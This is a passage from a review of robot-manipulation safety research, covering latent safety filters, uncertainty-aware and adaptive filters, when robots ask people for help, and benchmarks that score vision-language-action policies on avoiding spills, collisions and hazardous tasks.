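Which version of the larger model is better depends on how common hazards are and how much a refusal matters. If one request in a hundred is hazardous, leaving out the image prevents about 8 more hazardous actions per 10,000 requests but causes about 1,100 more needless refusals. That is worthwhile only if a hazardous action is more than about 130 times as bad as a needless refusal. A fire is certainly that bad, but a few drops of juice on a tablecloth are not. A robot could therefore require stronger evidence before refusing when the possible harm is small.

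False alarms are much less disruptive when the robot reroutes than when it refuses the task. If the robot wrongly classifies a cup as a hazard to a closed book, a detour adds a few seconds, while a refusal leaves the person without a drink. A designer can therefore let a VLM list too many hazards, as long as most of them only change the robot's path. The 33 unnecessary constraints in the GPT-4o example would do little harm on a large table, but on a crowded desk they could block every route to the goal, which would have the same effect as a refusal.

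## Acting on objects whose behaviour the robot cannot predict

Listing hazardous pairs works when the danger depends mainly on where an object is, as with a cup of coffee above a laptop. With an open bag of sweets, whether the sweets fall out depends on which end of the bag the robot holds, how fast it lifts and how the bag folds, so nobody can draw a keep-out region that prevents a spill. But people can easily recognise a spill in a photograph, and a robot can learn from their labels.

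### Looking ahead for failures

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter that learns from recorded motions and from labels marking which images show a failure. They call it a latent safety filter because it works with latent states, the lists of numbers into which a neural network compresses camera images. It has four parts:

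1. A world model converts the current images into a latent state z and predicts the next latent state for any action.
2. A failure classifier gives each latent state a margin ℓ(z), which is positive if the scene looks safe and negative if it shows a failure, such as sweets on the table.
3. A value function V(z) estimates the lowest margin that will occur from now on if the robot does its best to avoid failure.
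4. A fallback policy chooses the action that leads to the highest value.

The value function satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

where z′ is the predicted latent state after action a. The maximum represents the robot's best available choice, and the minimum preserves the worst moment ahead. If V(z) is negative, the robot is going to fail whatever it does, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

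Suppose a robot holds the bag by its closed end, the current margin is 0.8, and the policy proposes a sharp upward pull. The table gives invented margins for the next three steps, assuming the robot does its best to recover after the first step.

| Step | Margin after a sharp pull | Margin after lowering the bag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| Lowest | −0.6 | 0.6 |

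If nothing worse happens later, the value after the pull is −0.6 and the value after lowering the bag is 0.6. The current value is min{0.8, max(−0.6, 0.6)} = 0.6, so the robot is still safe, but pulling would make it unsafe. A filter that checked only the next image would probably allow the pull, because the margins at step 1 are almost the same for both actions. Later improvements don't cancel the failure. If the spilled sweets rolled out of the camera's view at step 4 and the margin rose to 0.9, the lowest margin would still be −0.6.

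While the robot is running, the filter predicts the state that would follow the policy's proposed action. If that state's value, V, is above a threshold (0.3 on the real arm), the robot takes the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over. The safety critic in Recovery RL is similar, but it estimates the chance of a violation if the robot continues as usual, whereas V measures whether the best available actions could still prevent one.

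In a simulated test, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over. Although the policy had been trained with a penalty for toppling them, it toppled at least one in 36% of 50 runs. The filter reduced this to 20% and raised safe success from 64% to 80%. In one recorded accident, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and they had fallen by step 28.

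Nakamura and colleagues also tried a filter that limits the estimated risk of a violation, using the same world model. With a risk threshold of 0.1, violations still occurred in 28% of runs. Halving the threshold reduced this only to 22%, and the robot then left the task unfinished in 70% of runs.

### An open bag of Skittles

For a test on a real arm, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 motion sequences with an open bag of Skittles. In 1,000 of them the robot moved at random, in 150 a person steered it to pick up the bag without spilling, and in the other 150 the person spilled sweets. They then labelled the images that showed a spill. The method therefore still needs accidents, though minor ones. The researchers trained the value function and fallback policy entirely on the world model's predictions, without any further spills.

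They also needed a policy that would reliably spill, so they trained one on 100 demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end while a seal inside kept the sweets in. With an unsealed bag, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs and often lost about 85% of the sweets. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those four spills lost only one sweet.

The filter prevented spills without blocking nearly every action. A policy trained on careful lifts dropped one Skittle in 15 runs, both with the filter and without it. When a person steered the arm, the filter blocked a sharp pull on the closed end, slowed a side-to-side swing and allowed a lift by the open end.

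The damage in the two experiments had different causes. The sealed bag hid the consequences of a bad lift, so the Skittles policy could not learn them. The block-lifting policy had been penalised for toppling blocks but still toppled some. The same kind of filter reduced the damage in both cases because it adds a prediction of the consequences and a way to act on it.

### Safe predictions about unfamiliar things

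The filter worked less well on other sweets. Nakamura and colleagues replayed a recorded motion known to cause a spill. The filter prevented the spill with green and purple Skittles bags, and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with classic and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With the classic ones, it began to intervene before the sweets fell but didn't stop them from falling. The researchers suspect that the image-processing network represents all the bags similarly, and that the world model has learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

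A world model can predict a safe outcome for an accident that its training data never included. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car that must avoid two forbidden regions. The training data contained no examples of the car entering one of these regions. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that region, its images showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere. A value function trained on such predictions will rate the dangerous route as safe.

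Missing data can also make a robot too cautious. Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on data from a car that only drove straight or turned left. The resulting filter classified a state as unsafe if the car needed to turn right to avoid the obstacle. Both errors come from epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty caused by a lack of data. More recordings would reduce them, but nobody can record every way an object might fall, tear or spill.

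### Measuring unfamiliarity

Seo and colleagues' filter, UNISafe, also avoids actions whose outcomes the world model can't predict reliably. It detects these actions with an ensemble, a group of neural networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. The robot experiments used five networks, each trained to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The networks tend to agree about situations that are common in the training data, but they can disagree where there is no data, because nothing has trained them to make the same prediction.

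Each network predicts a mean and a spread. The spread accounts for randomness that more data wouldn't remove, such as which way a dropped sweet bounces. UNISafe excludes this by measuring

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is a form of entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For two networks that predict a single number with the same standard deviation σ and with means Δ apart, the formula reduces to

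u = −ln[(1 + e^(−Δ²/4σ²)) / 2]

If the means are 4 apart and σ is 1, the predictions hardly overlap and u is 0.67. If σ is 4, u is only 0.12 for the same gap, because both networks predict that the outcome could be almost anywhere in that range. If the means are equal, u is 0 no matter how large σ is.

UNISafe then treats an unfamiliar transition as a failure. It replaces the margin ℓ(z) in the value equation with

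min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where ε is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive constant. The margin is therefore negative if the scene shows a failure or if the networks disagree by more than ε. Because the value equation looks ahead, the robot can turn back while it still has a familiar action available, instead of noticing the problem once it no longer knows what any action will do.

### What the calibration guarantees

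If ε is too low, the robot will reject ordinary movements, and if it is too high, the robot will accept unfamiliar ones. Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to calculate a threshold. A new example of the same kind will stay within this threshold with a chosen probability.

They tested UNISafe on Jenga, where the robot must pull a block out of a tower and place it on top. To set ε for this task, they used 30 recorded runs that they had kept out of training. They scored each run by the level of disagreement that at most 10% of its steps exceed, and set ε to the 28th lowest score. If a new run comes from the same source as these 30, its score is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no higher than ε is at least 28/31, or about 90%.

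The guarantee is that, with at least 90% probability, the filter will accept as familiar at least 90% of the steps in a run like the recorded ones. This limits false alarms but not the number of new dangers the filter misses. An infinite ε would satisfy the same guarantee, and the filter would then accept every step as familiar.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 30 runs that the researchers might have recorded, so the figure for a particular set could easily be five percentage points lower. Seo and colleagues point out that a prediction can be wrong even when the transition is familiar. They do not claim a guarantee for the robot's behaviour as a whole.

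The evidence for UNISafe is therefore experimental. Its training data for Jenga consisted of 480 successful runs, 90 failures and 150 runs of random movement without contact. The researchers then replayed 50 recorded motions that had made the tower collapse. The failure rate was 8% with UNISafe and 82% with the earlier latent safety filter. UNISafe also intervened more often, in 19% of steps compared with 8% for the earlier filter. However, the tower always had the same arrangement of blocks, and replaying a motion can't show whether the robot could still finish its turn.

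UNISafe also stops the robot so that a person can help if even the fallback action leads to more disagreement than ε. In one demonstration, changing the colour of the target block did not make the robot stop, but a much larger change in the scene did.

### The cost of caution

A robot in a new kitchen encounters unfamiliar objects all day. If it treats every unfamiliar outcome as a failure, it may get very little done. Seo and colleagues provide some evidence on this from a simulated task in which the robot pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. They tested one policy trained by reinforcement learning and another by imitation:

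| Policy | Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | Earlier latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Imitation | None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| Imitation | Earlier latent filter | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| Imitation | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

With UNISafe, the imitation policy left more than a quarter of its runs unfinished. But it completed more runs safely than it did without a filter, so most of the unfinished runs would otherwise have ended in failure.

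The filter's performance depends heavily on how it measures uncertainty. When the researchers used a measure that also counted ordinary randomness, the reinforcement learning policy left 28% of runs unfinished and succeeded safely in only 54%, less than with no filter. A robot that can't distinguish randomness in how a sweet bounces from a lack of data about a bag may be better off without such a filter, unless failures are much worse than unfinished tasks.

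Caution about unfamiliar situations should also restrict a robot less as it gathers more data. For a simulated car, Seo and colleagues started with data from 1,000 careful drives and added different numbers of random ones. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a filter's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states. With no random drives, the earlier filter scored 50%, no better than guessing, and UNISafe scored 84%. With 1,000 random drives, both scored 97%.

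*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) investigates a different reason for excessive caution. A filter that works on latent states can't distinguish two situations if the network gives them the same latent state. If one is dangerous and the other is safe, the filter has to accept both or refuse both.

To measure how often this happens, they sort recorded actions into cells, each containing similar latent states and similar actions. The "overlap" is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. Suppose that of 100 safe actions, 60 are in a cell with no dangerous ones, 30 share a cell with one dangerous action, and 10 share a cell with twenty. The overlap is 40%. To refuse every dangerous action, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also refuse at least that share of the safe ones.

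The researchers tested three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball to a goal and must avoid the walls and a block that is in a different place each time. They used the same planner throughout and calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions, so that the comparison would be fair. In the table, "block dangers" are actions that were dangerous only because of the block.

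| Source of the latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block dangers accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate network trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

With no filter, the planner also reached 72% of goals, but 37% of all runs ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. The filter with the separate network reduced these figures to 6% and 1%. The other two filters kept wall collisions to at most 1%, but stopped the planner before it reached most of its goals.

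The first two designs performed badly because their latent states had lost almost all information about the block, although the camera images showed it. Mootz and colleagues checked this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the ordinary world model distinguished none of the pairs, while the filter with the separate network distinguished 86%.

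A poor representation of the scene can therefore cause much of a filter's caution, and designers can reduce that caution without accepting more danger overall. This weakens the objection that safety filters inevitably make robots useless. But the study covers only one simulated maze and doesn't test a rule like UNISafe's, which blocks actions because they are unfamiliar.

The 2% target has the same weakness as SafeVLA's single limit on five kinds of violation. The target covers all dangers together, so the first filter could meet it and still accept 15% of the actions that are dangerous because of the block.

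### Adapting to prediction errors

An ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's networks had all learned from the same ordinary driving, so their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's recent prediction errors. At each step, they compare the latent state it predicted with the one the encoder infers from the new camera images, and they use these errors to set a radius q around the next prediction. The filter uses the lowest value V of any latent state within that radius, instead of the value of the predicted state. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the predicted state has a value of 0.5. If the radius includes a state with a value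 of 0.1, the filter uses 0.1 and switches to the fallback policy.

The radius adjusts by a method called adaptive conformal inference. At step t, it is large enough to cover a share 1 − αₜ of the past errors. After each step, αₜ changes according to

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

where α is the target share of errors outside the radius, λ is a step size, and errₜ is 1 if the latest error was outside and 0 otherwise. The experiments used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. A single miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, for example from 0.20 to 0.16, so the radius grows to cover 84% of past errors. A prediction within the radius raises αₜ by 0.01. Four such predictions cancel one miss, which keeps the long-run share of misses near one in five. The radius also has an upper limit, and it starts at that limit because the robot has no errors to learn from yet.

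In a simulated manipulation task, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When the researchers disrupted the world model, for example by giving it delayed images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often didn't finish, because it repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar and triggered the fallback policy until the robot stalled. The adaptive filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the earlier latent filter. It also left more runs unfinished than it had without the disruptions. Cao and Bansal attribute this partly to the task policy, which had not been trained to resume after an interruption.

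They then had a real arm use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and counted a failure if the tomato landed anywhere else. They replayed recorded motions 480 times in total across four filters. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, both UNISafe and the adaptive filter prevented many failures. When the images were delayed, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the adaptive one.

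Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error can exceed the radius, but the limit is loose. With the settings they used on the real arm, it guarantees with 75% probability that at most 62% of errors in a 100-step run exceed the radius. The limit applies only to prediction errors, and they acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee of safety.

A more basic limitation is that the filter can react to an error only after detecting it. This works if a bag begins to slide differently from the prediction a second before the sweets fall out. But if the first sign of a hidden crack in a glass is the glass breaking, the filter will detect the error too late. The large starting radius provides some protection, but only against states close to what the world model predicted.

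### Predicting what is about to fall

A robot may be able to use general knowledge of physics to anticipate some accidents. Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Semantic Safety*, use a vision-language model to predict falling objects. They tested their system on a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. In one scene, a light fixture hangs loosely from the ceiling above an empty floor. A filter that considers only the current positions of objects would not slow the robot down until the fixture was already falling.

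The VLM predicts from a short video that the fixture is loose, will detach within a certain period, such as the next eight seconds, and will fall freely. A motion model calculates where the fixture would be for up to 17 possible detachment times. The system uses conformal prediction to add a safety margin and adjusts the robot's speed so that the robot can always brake before reaching the danger area. In one run, the robot began braking 2.9 seconds before the fixture came off, waited, and then walked around the debris.

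The other scenes had a ball rolling into a stack of blocks and a row of falling dominoes. Across 150 runs per method, the full system avoided all collisions in 99.3% of runs, compared with 43.3% for a filter with the same braking manoeuvre but no forecast and 37.3% for OmniVLA, a learned navigation policy. Without the conformal margin, the system's rate was 98.7%, one run fewer, so almost all of the improvement came from the forecast rather than the calibration.

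The comparison with the other braking filter is good evidence that a missing prediction can cause accidents, since both filters could brake in the same way. But the score counts stopping as safe even if the robot never reaches its goal. The system also needs a list of the objects to watch. Kim and colleagues assume that the robot's actions don't affect how these objects move, which excludes hazards that the robot causes itself, the usual kind in manipulation. A robot arm would need a forecast for each action it might take, such as pulling out a mug that supports a stack of plates.

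### Asking a person

When a robot can't predict an outcome well enough, it can ask a person for help. A robot that asks too often saves people little work, so researchers have tried to make robots ask only when necessary.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that uses conformal prediction to choose when a robot should ask for help. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one on it. A language model suggests up to four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the language model gives each option a probability. The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a cut-off. It goes ahead if only one option remains and asks the person to choose if there are several.

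The cut-off comes from about 400 example scenarios in which people have marked the correct option. If the language model gave the correct option a probability of at least 0.2 in 85% of them, a cut-off of about 0.2 will keep the correct option in about 85% of new scenarios of the same kind. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.6 and the metal one 0.3, both are above the cut-off, so the robot asks which to use. For a task with several steps, the calibration uses the lowest probability that the language model gave to any correct step, so that the 85% guarantee covers the whole task.

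KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than the alternatives that Ren and colleagues tested. Its guarantee covers task completion and holds only if the person answers correctly. It also offers little protection if the person chooses the metal bowl.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, object that KnowNo assumes the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses. A robot may be certain which mug someone wants and still be unable to lift it without spilling. In their method, the policy proposes several action sequences, a world model predicts the outcome of each, and a VLM describes the outcomes in words and compares them with the instruction. The VLM can also choose "none of the above". Conformal prediction then determines which options remain:

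| Options that remain | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| One action sequence | Carries it out |
| More than one option | Asks what the person wants |
| Only "none of the above" | Asks the person to take over and correct the movement |

Distinguishing the two kinds of help is useful because answering a question takes a person a few seconds, while correcting a movement takes longer and requires more skill. The corrections become training data for a small addition to the policy, so the robot should need less help with the same problem later. In ambiguous situations, the method did 30% better than earlier methods that didn't calibrate the VLM. But if the world model wrongly predicts that an unfamiliar bag will stay closed, the VLM receives a description of a successful lift, and nothing in that description would lead it to choose "none of the above".

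Two studies from November 2026 consider when asking for help is worthwhile. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calibrates the level of uncertainty at which a VLA model asks an expert for help. It tests each level on complete runs of the task, because a slightly uncertain action early on can cause a failure much later. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), the robot learns to predict whether help would improve its progress, which may depend on the helper's skill.

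When a robot decides whether to ask for help, whether the help would improve the result matters more than how uncertain the robot is. Suppose the robot assigns a penalty of 2 to interrupting someone and 100 to breaking a glass. Asking is worthwhile if it would reduce the chance of breakage by more than two percentage points. If a cracked glass has a 30% chance of breaking no matter who lifts it, the robot gains nothing by asking a person to lift it, although it could ask whether to leave the glass where it is.

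Asking also takes time. The filter for the Skittles bag checked the robot's actions 15 times a second, while a person may need several seconds to look up and answer. The robot can ask beforehand how to lift an unfamiliar bag, but once the sweets start to slide, it has to rely on its fallback policy.

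## Tests of whether current policies avoid harm

A robot has less need for safety filters and requests for help when its policy avoids harm by itself. Researchers measured how well policies do this in several tests in 2025 and 2026. The same policy can look much safer in one test than in another, depending on the tasks and on what the researchers count.

### What a fair test needs

A test of carefulness needs tasks that the robot can complete either safely or unsafely. If every way of reaching the goal does harm, or none does, the test can't separate careful policies from careless ones. For their benchmark SafeStage, Luo and colleagues kept only tasks that the robot could complete safely but where the most direct approach triggered the hazard. The test must also score safety separately from task success.

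A policy can also look safe because it does very little. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang et al., 2026) tested three VLA models on 200 simulated household tasks without first training them on those tasks. The models avoided violations in 78–83% of runs but completed fewer than 2%. In at least half of the runs without violations, the arm never touched an object that mattered for the task. When it did touch one, a violation followed in 30–54% of runs, depending on the model.

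Peng and colleagues therefore split the violation rate into two factors:

P(violation) = P(contact) × P(violation | contact)

Here "contact" means that the arm touched a relevant object. Before training on the tasks, the VLA model π0.5 made contact in 41% of runs and violated a rule in 54% of those, for an overall violation rate of 22%. After training on safe demonstrations, it made contact in 84% of runs and violated a rule in 21% of those, for an overall rate of 17.5%. For SmolVLA, another VLA model, the same training lowered the violation rate among runs with contact but raised the overall rate from 17% to 37%, because the model made contact much more often. The overall rate still matters because an active robot with moderate skill can break more objects than one that barely moves.

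In *SafeManip*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) instead divide the number of violations by the number of opportunities for one. For instance, each time the robot releases an object, their software checks whether the object comes to rest. Some of their rules depend on the order of events. After touching raw food, for example, the robot must sanitize whatever touched the food before it touches a clean bowl. They applied these rules to seven policies on 90 existing tasks from two simulated suites.

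On the simpler tabletop suite, policies that succeeded more often also committed fewer violations per opportunity. On the kitchen suite, the relationship seemed to reverse, and the researchers conclude that capability and safety are separate. But the kitchen correlation of 0.66 came from only five policies and was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that more capable policies are less safe. Every policy committed some violations even in its successful runs, which is better evidence for scoring capability and safety separately.

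### Hazards before, during and after the motion

SafeStage has 97 simulated tasks, which Luo and colleagues sorted by the earliest point at which a careful robot would behave differently:

- **At the start (27 tasks):** the scene already contains a hazard, such as a smartphone and a can resting on the Rubik's cube that the robot has to move. The robot may touch or grasp the cube, but it commits a violation if it starts to move the cube before dealing with what is on top.
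- **During the motion (40 tasks):** the hazard depends on the path, as when the robot carries a dumbbell past a fragile pair of glasses.
- **At the end (30 tasks):** the robot could leave something in a dangerous position, such as a bottle too close to the edge of a shelf.

They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7, DreamZero and Cosmos3, the last two of which build on world models. None of the four had any training on SafeStage. Each policy attempted every task 30 times with a plain instruction, which gave 2,910 runs per policy. The table combines all four:

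| Hazard | Success | Safe success | Share of successes that were unsafe | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30.5% | 3.8% | 87% | 91.8% |
| During the motion | 34.8% | 17.1% | 51% | 67.9% |
| At the end | 35.2% | 5.6% | 84% | 52.1% |
| All tasks | 33.7% | 9.8% | 71% | 69.7% |

Every policy did worst on hazards at the start of a task, with violation rates between 88% and 96%. The researchers chose tasks in which the direct approach is unsafe, so a robot that always went straight for the target would have a violation rate close to 100%. The policies therefore behaved almost as if these hazards weren't there.

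Cosmos3 was the most successful policy, completing 52% of its runs, and GR00T was the least successful, at 11%. Although Cosmos3 succeeded far more often, its successes were only slightly less likely to be unsafe (71%, compared with 79% for GR00T). GR00T had the lowest violation rate for hazards at the end of a run, at 39%. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is partly because it rarely got as far as placing the object.

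Scoring errors are unlikely to explain these results. When people reviewed videos of 240 runs without seeing the automatic scores, they confirmed 96% of the violations the software had flagged. The software had flagged 99% of the violations people found.

Every SafeStage task contains a hazard on the direct route, so the 71% figure doesn't mean that most successful runs in an ordinary kitchen would be unsafe. Training also affects how often successful runs are unsafe. After Peng and colleagues trained policies on safe demonstrations of their own tasks, between 6% and 21% of each policy's successful runs contained a violation.

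### Telling the policy to be careful

Luo and colleagues repeated the whole test with two longer instructions. One added a general request to work safely, and the other described the particular hazard and the precaution it required.

| Instruction | Success | Safe success | Share of successes that were unsafe | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 33.7% | 9.8% | 71% | 69.7% |
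| Task and general reminder | 33.7% | 10.1% | 70% | 68.9% |
| Task and specific warning | 22.0% | 5.9% | 73% | 71.6% |

The general reminder made almost no difference. The specific warning lowered violations at the end of the task from 52% to 46%, perhaps because fewer runs got that far. But it raised violations during the motion from 68% to 78%. This may be because instructions in training data usually name the objects a robot should handle, so mentioning a pair of glasses might draw the arm toward them. Luo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

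The policies may simply have failed to process the longer instructions correctly. Results from SafeManip support this explanation. Huang, Huynh and colleagues gave a version of GR00T a paragraph of safety advice, and its success rate fell from 43.9% to 26.4%. With a much longer list of rules, it fell to 6.9%. Both texts told the robot to stop if it couldn't continue safely, so some of the lost successes could be cases where it stopped as instructed. But if the robot had stopped whenever it was unsure, violations should have fallen sharply, and the violation rate only fell from 71.8% to 65.1%. The researchers describe this experiment as exploratory.

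Some policies are sensitive to small changes in wording. When Peng and colleagues replaced verbs and prepositions in the instructions with synonyms, SmolVLA lost nearly all its safe successes.

If unfamiliar wording is the problem, training a policy with the warnings should solve it. Peng and colleagues trained two versions of each of three policies on the same safe demonstrations, one with the safety rule in the instruction and one without. They then tested each version with the kind of instruction it had learned from. The table shows the share of runs without a violation, among those in which the arm touched a relevant object:

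| Policy | Closing a jar before lifting it: no rule → rule | Stacking objects: no rule → rule |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 61% → 74% | 70% → 62% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 51% → 64% | 38% → 31% |
| SmolVLA | 30% → 42% | 22% → 25% |

Stating the rule helped all three policies with the jar, where safety depends mainly on doing two steps in the right order. It did not reliably help with stacking, which takes more steps, and unfamiliar wording can't explain that result. Confusion therefore probably accounts for some of the drop in success caused by SafeStage's specific warnings, but not necessarily all of it. Adding an irrelevant sentence as long as the warning to SafeStage's instructions would test this directly. If success fell as much as it did with the warning, length alone would explain the drop.

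### Planners that only choose the steps

Warnings work much better when the system receiving them doesn't have to control the arm. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested VLMs as planners in 161 simulated household scenarios. At each step, the VLM chose one of 18 ready-made skills, such as opening a cabinet or placing an object, and the simulator carried it out.

IS-Bench is distinctive because it checks whether a robot takes each precaution at the right time. If a robot has to put an apple on a dirty plate, wiping the plate before or after adding the apple can leave the same final scene, but only wiping it first is safe.

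OpenAI's GPT-4o, given a general reminder to consider hazards, completed 81.3% of the tasks but only 33.8% safely. Asking it to identify the risks before planning reduced its success rate to 53.8% and left safe success at 33.8%. Stating the exact safety conditions in the prompt doubled safe success to 67.5%. In SafeStage, however, naming the hazard cut safe success by 40%. The two tests used different tasks and models, but the contrast fits the risk-field results of Sosa Guzmán and colleagues, whose system also left the movement to a separate module.

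With the general reminder, GPT-4o took 82% of the precautions, such as turning off the stove, that were needed after a risky step, but only 17% of those needed before one. A planner can infer from its own previous actions that the stove is on, but to clear away a bottle of oil before lighting the stove, it has to detect the bottle. Marking the visible objects in the images with boxes raised the share of hazards that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named in advance from 48% to 66%.

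These VLMs are old, and a current one would probably need less help to plan safely. In the tests by Sosa Guzmán and colleagues, GPT-6 missed far fewer hazards than GPT-4o.

### What vision-language models recognise

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether models recognize danger, separately from planning and movement. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes the first version, for which researchers turned injury reports from US hospitals into questions about which actions would make an injury more or less likely. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues added videos of accidents about to happen and images that test whether a model respects a particular robot's limits.

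They tested the leading models of September 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1:

| What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose the most likely injury in a written scene, from four options | 92% correct on average for the three models above |
| Judge whether the injury would be severe | 89% correct on average for the same three |
| Judge how a proposed action would change the risk | 74% correct for the top models |
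| Point only to objects that the robot can safely handle | 39–75% of answers broke a constraint |

The models were less accurate with video than with text. The gap was 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5, but smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini also estimated the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Its estimate was within half a second of the human judgement in 56% of the videos, though a cup could fall off a table in that time.

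The last row of the table covers knowledge of affordances. In one case, the model was told that the robot's gripper was a simple clamp that couldn't hold off-balance objects, and had to point to a place where the robot could grasp the object shown. Errors about the gripper were among the most common for both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Both models were much better at recognising what could injure a person than at working out what a particular robot could safely hold.

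Training can reduce this weakness. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on just 200 more examples, and its violation rate fell below that of every other model they tested. Google DeepMind had already trained its robotics models on ASIMOV questions, according to *Gemini Robotics* (2025). Its models are therefore compared with others on a test that the company designed and wrote partly with Gemini, although people supplied the correct answers.

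Newer models have replaced all of those that Jindal and colleagues tested, so the scores probably understate what VLMs can do now. It is less clear whether the gap between text and video has closed. Even high scores would show only that a model can recognise danger when asked about it, not that a policy built on that model takes the danger into account when it moves a robot arm.

### The same movement, safe or dangerous

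Chen and colleagues designed HazardArena to test whether policies take danger into account. The benchmark pairs safe and hazardous tasks that need almost the same movement, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife, so it can show whether a policy avoids the hazardous task or is unable to complete it.

The researchers trained four policies on the safe tasks only. As the policies got better at these, they also completed the hazardous versions more often. The final version of π0, for example, inserted a harmless object into its slot in 47% of simulated runs and put a dangerous one into a power outlet in 44%.

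They then tested π0 on a real arm, with 100 trials for each instruction. Harmless substitutes replaced the dangerous parts of the scene, including a soft mannequin for the baby and a power strip with no power. They compared π0 trained on safe tasks only with a version that had also learned from an equal number of refusal examples. In these examples, the arm starts toward the objects but returns to its resting position before it can do harm. The table shows how often each version completed the safe and hazardous tasks:

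| Hazardous version of the task | Safe training only: safe task | Safe training only: hazardous task | With refusals: safe task | With refusals: hazardous task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand a dangerous object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Push a utensil into a power strip | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette where it could start a fire | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
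| Throw away valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

Refusal examples almost eliminated the hazardous completions, and average performance on the safe tasks did not fall. But the researchers generated these examples from the same scenario templates as the test, so the result doesn't show that π0 would refuse an unfamiliar kind of hazard. In simulation, the remaining failures mostly occurred in pairs whose safe and hazardous versions looked very similar. Chen and colleagues suspect that the policies partly learned to recognise surface patterns instead of danger.

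### What low completion does not prove

Before the refusal training, π0 mixed cleaning products in only 17% of the real trials. Many of the other 83% were probably failed attempts rather than refusals, since it completed only 29% of the safe versions. A more skilful policy that was equally likely to attempt dangerous tasks would do more harm.

Chen and colleagues also recorded how far each simulated run got, to distinguish refusal from clumsiness. A run reaches the "commit" stage when the gripper or the object it should be carrying reaches a position where harm is imminent. π0 contaminated a pet's bowl in 29% of runs but reached the commit stage in 72%. Counting only completed hazards would have missed the 43% of runs in which the robot came close to contaminating the bowl but did not do so.

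Completion rates can misrank how dangerous policies are. On the hazardous outlet task, the policy NORA succeeded slightly less often than VLA-Adapter, another policy (34% against 36%). But NORA reached the commit stage in 62% of runs, compared with 46% for VLA-Adapter, so NORA was probably more dangerous.

The commit rate can also exaggerate the danger, because it counts an empty gripper in the critical position. But it is useful for checking what refusal training changed. Across the simulated hazardous tasks, refusal examples reduced π0's commit rate from 61% to 6%, so the training reduced how often the policy attempted the tasks, not only how often it completed them.

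### Failures without a collision

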